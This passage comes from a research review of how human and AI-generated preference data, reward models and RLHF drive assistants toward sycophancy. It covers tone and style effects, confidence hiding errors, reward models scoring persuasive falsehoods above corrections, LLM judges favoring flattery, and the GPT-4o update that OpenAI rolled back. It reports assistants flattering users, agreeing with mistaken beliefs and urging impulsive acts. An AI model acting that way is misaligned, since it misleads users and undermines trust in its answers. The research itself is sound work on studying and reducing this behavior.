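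A logistic regression fitted to the votes estimates a strength for each model, along with the effects of length, formatting, emojis and tone. With those effects accounted for, the strengths indicate how the models would compare if they wrote in a similar style. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. It was instructed to ignore the user's messages and judge only how the chatbot expressed itself, so that a calm answer about a funeral wouldn't count as negative.

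The researchers ran the regression with all the style features, then again with only tone and emojis. A positive coefficient means the feature helps a reply win.

| Feature | All style features | Tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
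| Number of emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Length | 0.238 | Left out |

Visitors preferred cheerful replies to neutral ones, but the effect was modest. Adding length and formatting to the regression reduced the coefficients for the two positive tones by between a third and a half, so part of the apparent preference for enthusiasm was a preference for longer or better-formatted answers. The coefficient for length was about eight times the one for a very positive tone, although this comparison depends on how the researchers scaled each feature. Emojis didn't help once the regression controlled for tone.

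The adjustment still lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7, which had a plainer style. Those models are now old, but any company that wants a high rank still has the same incentive.

Chen and colleagues also report unadjusted win rates, in which the effect looks larger. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But they had noticed that recent models seemed more expressive than older ones. If those models were also more capable, some of these wins would be due to better answers rather than enthusiasm.

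Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. The researchers suggest this is because some visitors ask a chatbot to roast them, then vote for the one that does it properly.

Tone also overlaps with disagreement in this analysis. LMArena's example of a very negative reply answers a question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The reply bluntly but correctly says that this never happened and calls the question nonsense. In the mildly negative example, the chatbot complains that a riddle contains an unnecessary detail and then gets the riddle wrong. Someone who votes against a negative reply could therefore be objecting to rudeness, to correction or to a wrong answer.

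### Replies that sound like a person

Much of an assistant's warmth consists of phrases such as "I'd be happy to help!" Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, found that people tend to choose replies with less of this. Their measure, HumT, uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate whether a piece of text sounds more like something a person said or something an "it" said:

HumT(reply) = log [P("He said" or "She said" followed by the reply) / P("It said" followed by the reply)]

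The measure uses GPT-2 to score how human a reply sounds. "Hello!" gets a positive score because GPT-2 rates greetings as likely to come from people, while a block of computer code gets a negative one. Only the first 300 characters are scored, so the measure mainly captures how a reply opens. Replies with warm language and personal pronouns, especially "I", tend to score high. The scores generally agreed with four annotators' judgments of what sounded human in samples of chatbot replies and web text.

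In HH-RLHF, PRISM, LMSys, UltraFeedback and the Reddit data, the chosen replies were on average less human-like than the rejected ones. They were also less warm and more socially distant, on similar measures that replace "he" and "it" with speakers such as a friend and a stranger. The largest difference in human-likeness was about 4%, in PRISM, and it didn't vary significantly with the participants' gender, race, age or experience with chatbots. Greetings were the only topic in PRISM where the chosen replies were more human-like, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

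In some of the published examples, people may have rejected replies because they were useless or false, rather than because they were warm. Asked how to make a piece of code asynchronous, one model replied, "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the chosen reply explained how to do it. Another model, asked how old it was, claimed to be 30. A fairer test of warmth would include replies that open in a friendly way and then give a good answer.

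The researchers came closer to such a test by changing the style of one model. They used DPO to train a Llama model on 500 pairs in which the chosen reply was the less human-like one. Paid participants then compared the trained model's replies with the original's on 500 prompts where the difference in tone was noticeable, with three people judging each prompt. The less human-like reply won on 40% of prompts and the original on 36%, a difference that could be due to chance, so participants showed no clear preference for replies with or without the pleasantries.

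Participants were divided in their comments. Some liked the original model for being "personable" and "engaging", while others called it "too friendly". Those who preferred the plainer replies often described them as less wordy. One disliked the AI "implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things", objecting more to insincerity than to a pleasant tone.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a copy of the Llama model on 500 random pairs, without selecting for tone, and it too became less human-like than the original. This is some evidence that ordinary preference data can make an assistant less chatty. In the chat questions of the RewardBench test, however, the replies marked correct were more human-like on average, and one reply beginning "Sure, I can help with that!" counted as better than one that answered the question directly. A developer who picks the reward model with the best score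 on those questions could bring back the tone that annotators had rejected.

*ELEPHANT* drew on four of the same datasets and found a preference for emotional validation, which seems to conflict with these findings. But that preference was clearest in requests for advice, where sympathy can be part of what the user wants. In the random pairs from HH-RLHF, few replies contained any validation, and chosen and rejected replies differed by only about one point. Validation also doesn't require a human persona. "It makes sense to be hurt when your sister forgets your birthday" acknowledges the user's feelings without pretending that the assistant has feelings too.

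The conflict with LMArena's results is harder to resolve. LMSys consists of earlier Arena votes, on models that were often chatty and unhelpful, while LMArena adjusted for which model wrote each reply. Enthusiasm and human-likeness are also different traits, since "What a fascinating result!" is enthusiastic but doesn't depend on an "I". Only running both measures on the same votes would show how much each difference matters.

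### Confidence can hide mistakes

Annotators usually notice when a reply is warm. Confidence is more troublesome because it can affect whether they notice that a reply is wrong. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) demonstrated this with models that are now obsolete, but the weakness it found was in the annotators.

The researchers asked five models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to write in different styles, such as like an authority or like someone cautious and unfamiliar with the topic. One group of annotators rated the replies for quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the language was. The researchers also carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate how many the annotators had missed.

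Annotators missed more factual errors in assertive replies than in cautious ones. They also thought cautious replies contained more factual errors than replies written without a special style, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious replies tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. An annotator who tried to reward accuracy could therefore have penalized the more accurate replies for sounding unsure.

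Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is perfect. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that assertiveness could raise quality ratings, or that people may find good replies more assertive. In a separate experiment, refusing to answer lowered a reply's quality rating the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

They also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model when their responses got the same quality rating. They offer this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. The models differed in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, so it's best to treat this result as a reason to run a better experiment.

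Movva and colleagues' results show how annotators treated confidence in the larger datasets:

| Dataset | What the reply does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
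| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's circumstances | +1 |

Arena's penalty for refusals is the largest in the table, but it isn't good evidence that visitors prefer confident replies. In the clearest examples, one model refused a request for sexual or otherwise harmful material, the other complied, and visitors voted for the one that complied. The 21-point penalty for cautious framing is more relevant because it applies to disclaimers, hypothetical wording and attributing views to other people, though an assistant could avoid all of these and still be wrong.

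PRISM's participants penalized replies that asserted a firm opinion and, more heavily, replies that wouldn't give one. Neutral discussions of religion did better (+9 points), as did replies that addressed a question about abortion (+11). On contested subjects, these participants seem to have wanted a substantive answer that didn't tell them what to think.

The HH-RLHF annotators objected to only some questions. Replies that avoided a generic "tell me more" had a win rate 4 points higher, and replies that asked something specific or offered concrete details and resources had a win rate 6 points higher. This fits the annotators' instructions, which criticized a needless question about someone's pets.

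Annotators also seem to have accepted a modest tone when it came with an answer. In the *ELEPHANT* comparison, the replies they chose were more often indirect than the ones they rejected (47% to 41%). An indirect reply such as "You might try feeding the cat and dog side by side" still gives the user something to act on, unlike "I'm not sure, it depends on the animals." Movva and colleagues' feature combines expressions of uncertainty with failures to answer, so the 14-point penalty doesn't show how annotators would treat a reply that gives its best guess and admits some doubt.

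A reward model may not distinguish useful caution from evasion. Suppose a user asks when a museum opens on Monday. If the museum is closed that day, "Probably at ten, but many museums close on Mondays, so check first" is more useful than "Ten o'clock." But "probably" and "check first" also appear in replies that dodge the question, and annotators mostly rejected those. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF could learn never to express uncertainty. They say a 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues, *Relying on the Unreliable*, already found that training on this dataset makes models more overconfident.

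## What reward models learn from these choices

A reward model can copy annotators' preferences, weaken them or exaggerate them. If annotators choose praise over criticism 55% of the time, an exact copy scores the praise about 0.2 higher. Few studies report the size of such gaps. Most report how often the flattering reply scores higher, which can mislead. A reward model that scored praise 0.2 higher in every pair would favor it 100% of the time by this measure, even though it had learned the annotators' mild preference exactly.

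### Persuasive replies to mistaken users

The best-known test is now dated because it used the reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. That reward model learned from people's judgments of helpfulness, including some from HH-RLHF, and from a language model's judgments of harmlessness.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and from *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast about health and diet myths. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. The team sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each one being true. "Sound can travel through a vacuum" is in the easiest group, and "all rocks are solid" is in the hardest.

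In each prompt, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers prepared three types of reply. For a user who believes that diamonds form from coal, they might look like this:

| Reply | Example | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Bare correction | "I don't think that's right." | One of three stock sentences written by people |
| Explained correction | "Most diamonds are older than the first land plants, so they can't have come from coal." | A model told to refute the belief |
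| Sycophantic reply | "Yes! Coal is mostly carbon, and deep underground, heat and pressure turn it into diamond." | A model told to deceive people subtly and persuasively |

The sycophantic replies had a large advantage because the model wrote 4,096 of them for each misconception, and the researchers kept the one that a related reward model scored highest.

Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time.

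The 95% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a bare correction gives the user no reason to believe it, and the reward model may have scored it low for being useless. The 45% figure is more worrying but also less certain. Each difficulty level has only about 33 misconceptions, so chance could move the figure by 17 points in either direction. A few of the hardest items are also debatable, such as the claim that the Weight Watchers program is "sensible and long-standing". The researchers call the set a proof of concept and accept that some of the statements may be true. The hardest misconceptions are also the ones Claude 2 was most likely to treat as true, so its reward model may have made the same factual mistake as the user rather than simply rewarding agreement.

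Five crowdworkers also compared the sycophantic reply with the explained correction for each misconception, making 1,330 judgments in all. They received minimal instructions to read the prompt and both replies and say which was better. The researchers told them not to look anything up, because they wanted to see how well people judge answers on subjects they don't know. None of the workers had stated the misconception themselves, which the researchers expected to make their judgments more reliable.

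The workers usually preferred the explained correction, but less consistently as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model had the same weakness and could have learned it from people like these workers. This is unconfirmed because the reward model was trained on other people's choices, and annotators with a search engine might have caught more of the falsehoods. The workers also never saw the bare corrections, so it is unknown whether people would have chosen the persuasive falsehood over "I don't think that's right" as often as the reward model did.

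### The same reward model with a request for the truth

In another test, Sharma and colleagues again had a model write 4,096 replies to each misconception, instructing it to be sycophantic. Some replies corrected the user anyway. The researchers then compared three ways of picking the best reply.

One was the ordinary Claude 2 reward model. Another was a hypothetical "oracle" that always picks a truthful reply if there is one. The last, a "non-sycophantic" reward model, was the Claude 2 reward model with no further training, but with an extra exchange added to the start of the conversation before it scores each reply. In that exchange, the user warns that their beliefs may be mistaken and asks the assistant to judge only the facts, and the assistant agrees.

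On the hardest misconceptions, the oracle picked a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time, because none of the 4,096 replies clearly corrected the user. The ordinary reward model did so about 75% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic reply higher than a truthful one among the 4,096. Even so, picking replies by its scores produced more truthful replies overall than picking at random, and adding the request for truth increased the number further.

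That request improved the reward model's choices without changing its parameters, so the model must already have been able to detect some of the false replies. It gave their falsity too little weight when the user hadn't asked for the truth. This may reflect how annotators choose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that annotators' preference for agreement with valid claims was weaker when users seemed open to disagreement, and a user who asks the assistant to ignore their opinions is very open to it.

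### When the user suggests a wrong answer

Newer reward models still favor agreement with users who are wrong. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on questions about mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest. Then they added a suggestion from the user, such as "I think it's Sydney", and checked whether the correct answer still scored highest. Unlike the misconception test, this presumably rules out lack of knowledge as the explanation, because the reward model had already picked the correct answer without the suggestion.

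| Reward model | Sides with the user when the user is wrong | Sides with the user when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | Over 99% |
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 63% | 60% |

A perfect reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. DeBERTa favored users' suggestions about equally often whether they were right or wrong, so any suggestion seems to have overridden its previously correct judgments. AllenAI-Llama-8B is a much better reward model in general, but it favored wrong suggestions nearly as often as DeBERTa did.

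The three Skywork models had the same training pipeline but started from different language models, and their rates for wrong suggestions range from 24% to 43%. So a reward model's sycophancy depends on the language model it started from as well as the choices it was trained to predict. Yang and colleagues similarly found that assistants were already sycophantic before preference training.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias toward agreeing with the user. They estimated which direction in a reward model's internal activations corresponds to agreement and removed it before the model produced its score. This worked fairly well for some simpler biases, such as a preference for long replies. For agreement, it couldn't reduce support for wrong suggestions without also reducing support for right ones or causing some other problem. One would expect this if annotators often chose the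 agreeing reply because the user was right.

### Flattery added to a plain reply

Much flattery concerns opinions or simply praises the user, so it can't be checked against a right answer the way a suggestion about a capital city can. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of flattery by rewriting replies to add a single trait. The traits they studied were sycophancy, length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness.

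To test for sycophancy, the researchers began with 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o answered each question. A language model then rewrote the answer to make it more sycophantic, and rewrote that version to remove the sycophancy. The researchers compared the two rewrites, rather than using the original answer, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. In an example about the benefits of exercise, the plain reply just mentions the benefits, while the sycophantic one opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and then calls the question insightful.

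Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the human verdict. The skew rate is how often a model prefers the reply with the added trait, and the miscalibration rate is how often its preference differs from the human verdict. For example, a model that picks the flattering reply in 60 of 100 pairs has a skew rate of 60%. If its preference differs from the human verdict in 35 of the 100 pairs, its miscalibration rate is 35%.

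Averaged over the five traits, the presence of a trait had a correlation of +0.36 with the four reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, and the reward models disagreed with the human verdict on 39.4% of pairs. The most serious disagreements were over vagueness and jargon, so these averages don't show that reward models exaggerate a human weakness for flattery.

On sycophancy alone, people chose the flattering reply about half the time, and the reward models chose it about as often or somewhat less. But the reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs (their miscalibration rate), compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. They were therefore only a little better than chance at predicting which flattering replies people would like.

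Some of that error comes from the human judgments. With three judgments per pair, the majority could easily have gone the other way on a close call, so even a perfect reward model would get some of those pairs wrong. Still, a correct overall rate is little reassurance to a developer, because a reward model could match it by scoring empty praise highly in one conversation and marking down deserved encouragement in another.

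Jargon is a better example of reward models exaggerating a preference. In 2,500 pairs from their training data, when only one reply contained jargon, it was the chosen reply 54.4% of the time. In the rewriting test, the reward models favored jargon far more often than people did. Part of this difference could come from counting only which reply scored higher, since a small score advantage for jargon would be enough to win most pairs. List formatting had a larger advantage in the training data, at 65.5%, but people also favored it in the test, so the reward models agreed with them on most of those pairs.

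It is also unclear whose preferences these reward models learned. All four were trained on a collection from Skywork, a Chinese AI company, that combines several datasets. One of them, HelpSteer2, contains human judgments, but others are synthetic, meaning that language models wrote the replies, judged them or both. Bharadwaj and colleagues say that humans chose the preferred replies in this collection, which is only partly true. When one of these reward models scores replies differently from people, it may be accurately reproducing a language model's preferences.

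### LLM judges and flattery

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge the same pairs. These language models chose the flattering reply 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The comparison isn't quite even, because people could declare a tie, which the researchers' formula counts as a vote against the flattering reply, while the judges had to pick one. Having to pick a winner in every pair would also make a judge's slight but consistent preference look large. But these problems seem unlikely to account for a difference of 25 points or more. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

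This result matters because language models now supply the judgments in most popular DPO datasets. A developer who switched from people to one of these three judges would probably have made the data more flattering. A judge's instructions can make this worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an LLM judge can reward agreement and penalize correction when it turns values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony into grading criteria.

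### A reward model before and after HH-RLHF

Comparing a finished reward model with people can't show which of its preferences came from a particular dataset. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) could study the effect of adding one dataset, HH-RLHF, because OpenAssistant had released two versions of a reward model. One was trained on three datasets of summaries, answers to questions and other tasks, and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF. The second version appears to be the DeBERTa model in the table above.

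GPT-4 Turbo labeled the replies in all 160,800 pairs in the dataset for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then used regression to estimate each feature's "imprint", which is how much it adds to a reply's score when the prompt and the other features stay the same.

Before training on HH-RLHF, the reward model scored harmless text 0.85 lower than harmful text. After training, it scored harmless text 2.09 higher. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 2.09 advantage corresponds to an 89% chance that annotators choose the harmless reply, other things being equal. Training on people's choices also reduced the advantage for eloquent text from 1.40 to 0.81, which lowers the predicted chance that annotators choose an eloquent reply from 80% to 69%.

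The final model also rewarded positive sentiment and penalized replies in which the assistant presented itself as human. The penalty fits the results in *HumT DumT*, where annotators preferred less human-like replies.

To test the effect of tone more directly, Revel and colleagues had a small language model rewrite about 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning. They looked only at replies whose labels for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same. The odds that the reward model would switch to the rejected reply rose by 13% when the rewriting made the chosen reply less positive, and by 12% when it made the rejected reply more positive. Changes in eloquence and coherence had no significant effect. These shifts are small, but they suggest that the reward model rewards a positive tone in itself, not just because positive replies tend to be more useful.

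The reward model disagreed with the annotators on 26% of the pairs, even though it had trained on this dataset. That rate is normal for HH-RLHF, since Anthropic's own, much larger reward model did no better. Where both versions of the reward model disagreed with the annotator, GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the annotator's choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where both versions agreed with the annotator. Some of the choices they disagreed with were probably careless, and developers don't want a reward model to reproduce those. But the two versions may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement with each other doesn't prove the annotator wrong.

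### Confident wrong answers

Annotators in several datasets penalized replies that expressed uncertainty, but many of those replies also failed to answer the question. Fein and colleagues isolated the effect of expressing uncertainty by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a direct answer, leaving the answer itself unchanged.

When both versions of an answer were wrong, all five reward models tended to score the direct one higher. Developers should want the reverse, since users are more likely to check an answer that comes with a warning. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. So in some cases, "It's Sydney" scored higher than "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's Canberra."

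The researchers also added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to correct answers and checked which version each reward model scored highest. Ideally, a reward model would favor high confidence on questions it can answer and low confidence on those it can't. The correlation between the favored label and the reward model's own accuracy ranged from nearly zero for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

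These reward models were trained on different mixtures of data, so the results can't be traced to the annotators of any one dataset. But the results show that reward models, like annotators, score replies lower for hedging, even when the replies answer the question.

### Habits that matter more than sycophancy

A reward model can predict an annotator's choice by learning a general rule or by memorizing that particular pair of responses. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured generalization and memorization on PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. They trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of each dataset, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from five. If the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 90% when trained on the pair but only 40% otherwise, it has mostly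 memorized the pair.

Only the predictions for unseen pairs reflect general rules, and these are the ones that matter when a reward model scores an assistant's new replies. To explain these predictions, the researchers labeled the replies for 84 features. Three of these are forms of social sycophancy from *ELEPHANT*, including acceptance of the user's framing. The researchers then estimated how much each group of features contributed to the reward model's success. The table gives the average size of the contribution for some of the groups. The numbers have no natural unit, so they are useful mainly for comparing groups within a column.

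| Group of features | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the reply | 0.44 | One model wrote them all |
| Length and complexity | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behavior | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Emotion | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Politeness | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Length and complexity mattered about nine times as much as sycophancy in PRISM and ten times as much in Community Alignment. The reward models had learned that longer, more complex and more compliant replies usually win, and they applied this rule too widely. When an annotator preferred a short reply, the models tended to rank the pair wrongly unless they had memorized it.

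The figures for sycophancy are low partly because two replies seldom differ on it. But sycophancy also ranked low among the groups when Verhoeven and colleagues considered only pairs that differed on it. A small language model produced the labels, and the reward models had only 1 billion parameters. A shorter set of runs with 3-billion-parameter models led to the same conclusions.

Framing was the exception, as the reward models did markedly worse on unseen pairs in which only the chosen reply accepted the user's framing without question. They seem to have predicted that annotators would reject such replies, and to have fit the cases in which annotators preferred them only by memorizing them. On this point, the reward models may have been less sycophantic than some of the annotators. The evidence is better for PRISM than for Community Alignment, where replies so rarely differ in these ways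 that the estimates are unreliable.

The largest influence in PRISM was which of the 21 models had written the reply. The reward models weren't given this information, but they could pick up each model's style from the text. They learned which styles participants usually preferred, and often failed to predict when a reply from a generally popular model would lose. Fein and colleagues also found that reward scores depend on how closely a reply resembles the writing of particular language models, though the average effect was weak.

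This suggests an indirect way for a reward model to learn flattery. If one chatbot gives the best answers and also opens most of them with "Great question!", participants may choose its replies for the answers while the reward model learns to score that chatbot's style highly, including the opening phrase. The reward model could then reward "Great question!" in front of a bad answer, even if every participant found the phrase annoying.

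## How training on the reward changes the assistant

A reward model scores replies, and how much those scores change an assistant depends on what the assistant was already likely to write and how hard developers train it toward high scores. Shapira and colleagues worked out how these combine, and found that training against a single reward model can make an assistant more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others.

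### How a small preference grows

Shapira and colleagues start from the ideal solution to RLHF, which multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(βr), a weight that grows with the reply's reward r. Their β is one divided by the β in the KL penalty, so a higher value means stronger optimization for reward.

Say a user is wrong about something. The starting model agrees in 30% of its replies and corrects the user in the other 70%, and the reward model scores every agreeing reply 0.5 higher than every correction. With β at 1, an agreeing reply gets e^0.5, or about 1.65, times the weight of a correction. The share of agreeing replies after training is then:

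(0.3 × 1.65) / (0.3 × 1.65 + 0.7) = 41%

The table gives the same calculation for other score gaps and values of β. In every case, the starting model agrees 30% of the time.

| Score gap in favor of agreement | Annotators' split that would produce it | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55–45 | 34% | 39% | 54% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 62–38 | 41% | 54% | 84% | 98% |
| 1 | 73–27 | 54% | 76% | 98% | Over 99% |

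Along each row, the annotators' preference stays the same while the training gets stronger. In HH-RLHF, annotators prefer the more agreeing reply by roughly 55–45 overall, if ties count as half a win for each side. This preference has little effect when training is weak, but with β at 10 it turns an assistant that usually corrects the user into one that usually agrees.

Real replies don't fall into two groups with fixed scores, so Shapira and colleagues proved a general version:

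change in agreement = covariance of agreement and exp(βr) / average of exp(βr)

The covariance and the average are both over the starting model's replies. The covariance is positive if agreeing replies tend to have above-average weights, and agreement rises exactly when that is so. The same formula works for any measurable behavior, such as praise or hedging. When each reply either agrees or doesn't, and p is the share that agrees before training, it becomes:

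change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (average weight of agreeing replies − average weight of the others) / average weight of all replies

In the example, that is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.65 / 1.19, or about 11 points.

Because of the p × (1 − p) part, training changes little if the starting model nearly always does the same thing. A model that agrees 1% of the time would rise to only 1.6% under the conditions that took the other model from 30% to 41%. A reward model's bias toward agreement should therefore matter least on questions like the capital of Australia, where the assistant gives the same answer whatever the user thinks. It should matter more when a user asks whether a poem is ready for a magazine, since the assistant might agree or disagree.

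Because the weights are exponential, a few very high-scoring replies can outweigh all the rest. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually clear and kind, score 3. Agreement has the higher average score (1 against 0.15), and with β at 1 its share of replies rises from 30% to 37%. With β at 2 its share falls to 13%, because the few excellent corrections now outweigh everything else. The reverse can happen if a handful of sycophantic replies are exceptionally persuasive. A developer who sees less sycophancy after light training therefore can't assume that more of the same training would continue the trend.

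Best-of-N sampling has a similar formula, except that a reply's weight depends on its rank among the model's possible replies rather than on its score. How consistently a score gap appears therefore matters, but its size doesn't. If every agreeing reply beat every correction by 0.01, the best of 16 would be an agreeing reply whenever the 16 included one, which is 99.7% of the time. Actual scores vary for many other reasons, such as length, so a gap that small would usually have little effect on which reply ranks first.

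### Which comparisons create the gap

Training can strengthen a preference for agreement only if the reward already contains it. Shapira and colleagues trace this preference to one kind of comparison, where an annotator chooses between a reply that agrees with a mistaken user and one that corrects them. Comparisons between two replies that both agree with the user can't create the preference.

For each of these mixed pairs, the researchers take the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing reply, then average the results. If the average is positive, an ideal reward model gives agreeing replies a higher average score, and light training makes the assistant agree more.

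The average log-odds can disagree with a count of votes. Suppose 90% of the agreeing replies are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Annotators then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), because each absurd reply lowers the average more than nine plausible ones raise it. Very light training would make the assistant agree a little less, but stronger training would make it agree more, because the absurd replies would disappear and leave the plausible ones. With β at 1, agreement would rise from 30% to 37%.

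Annotators can reward agreement with a user who thinks a tax is too high and also with one who thinks it is too low. The reward model could then learn to score agreement highly without learning anything about the tax. Including equal numbers of users on each side of a debate therefore doesn't remove the bias toward agreeing with each user.

The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that reaches the ideal solution. It also treats each prompt separately, as though annotators had judged replies to every possible message. A real reward model has to extrapolate to prompts outside its training data.

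### Tests on open reward models

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models favor agreement. They used factual questions from the test set that Sharma and colleagues released, with a user's opinion added. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the assistant has already answered and the user objects, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

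For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies with instructions to support the user's view and 64 with instructions to stick to the facts. Three small open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all the replies. The researchers chose reward models trained on comparisons made by people rather than by a language model.

On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The researchers call this a positive reward tilt. It was slightly more common when the user objected to an answer than when the user suggested one. It was about equally common in all three reward models, regardless of size.

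On most prompts, therefore, these reward models would train an assistant to correct the user. The percentages also don't measure the net effect, because a few large reward gaps in favor of agreement could outweigh many small ones against it.

Some of the tilt may come from style rather than agreement. An instruction to support the user probably makes replies more encouraging and assertive, and reward models often score that style higher whatever the reply says. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this but didn't control for length or tone. At least one prompt is also a poor test of sycophancy, because the user asks for the assistant's favorite color and suggests blue.

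They next tested whether the tilt predicts how an assistant's replies change when they are selected for higher scores. They sorted the prompts by the direction of the tilt, had a different language model write N new replies to each prompt, and kept the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N sampling. As N increased, the chosen replies became more sycophantic on prompts with a tilt toward agreement and less sycophantic on prompts with the opposite tilt.

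That result is less impressive because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the replies. But the new replies came from a model that had no part in the sorting and no instructions to agree or disagree, so the artificial replies alone don't explain the tilt. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the original over the full set of prompts.

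If the reward favors sycophancy on some prompts and discourages it on others, that would help explain why preference training raised sycophancy in only some of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, because an assistant's score on a test depends on which prompts the test contains.

### Mixed results from Claude 2

Sharma and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in 2023 when they studied how Claude 2's reward model affected three kinds of sycophancy. Few companies have published comparable work on a commercial assistant during training.

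The three measures work as follows:

- Feedback sycophancy is how much more positive the assistant's comments on an argument are when the user likes the argument than when the user dislikes it.
- Answer sycophancy is how far the assistant's accuracy moves when the user tentatively suggests or rejects an answer.
- Mimicry sycophancy is how often the assistant repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The researchers used 15 famous poems that the assistants could attribute correctly when asked. In one case, the user credits John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, and the assistant analyzes it as Plath's.

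In the best-of-N test, a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and Claude 2's reward model picked the best from samples of up to 32 of them. Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as the samples got larger, so on these prompts the reward model on balance selected against sycophancy, though less strongly than when the researchers added a request for the truth.

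During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, feedback and mimicry sycophancy increased. Mimicry therefore moved in opposite directions under the two methods, even though both used the same reward model. Sharma and colleagues left the explanation to later work. The starting models may have differed. Reinforcement learning also used Anthropic's own mix of training prompts, and probably few of them were about misattributed poems. An assistant that learns from other prompts to go along with the user may do the same with poems, even if the reward model would have preferred a correction there.

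Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues argue that if the reward model had strongly discouraged sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have removed it. The argument seems reasonable for behavior that came up often in training, but it is less convincing for rare situations, where the assistant would have had few chances to learn.

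### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training that made an assistant more flattering is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over April 24 and 25, 2025. By April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

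OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, the assistant was overly supportive but insincere. In a longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

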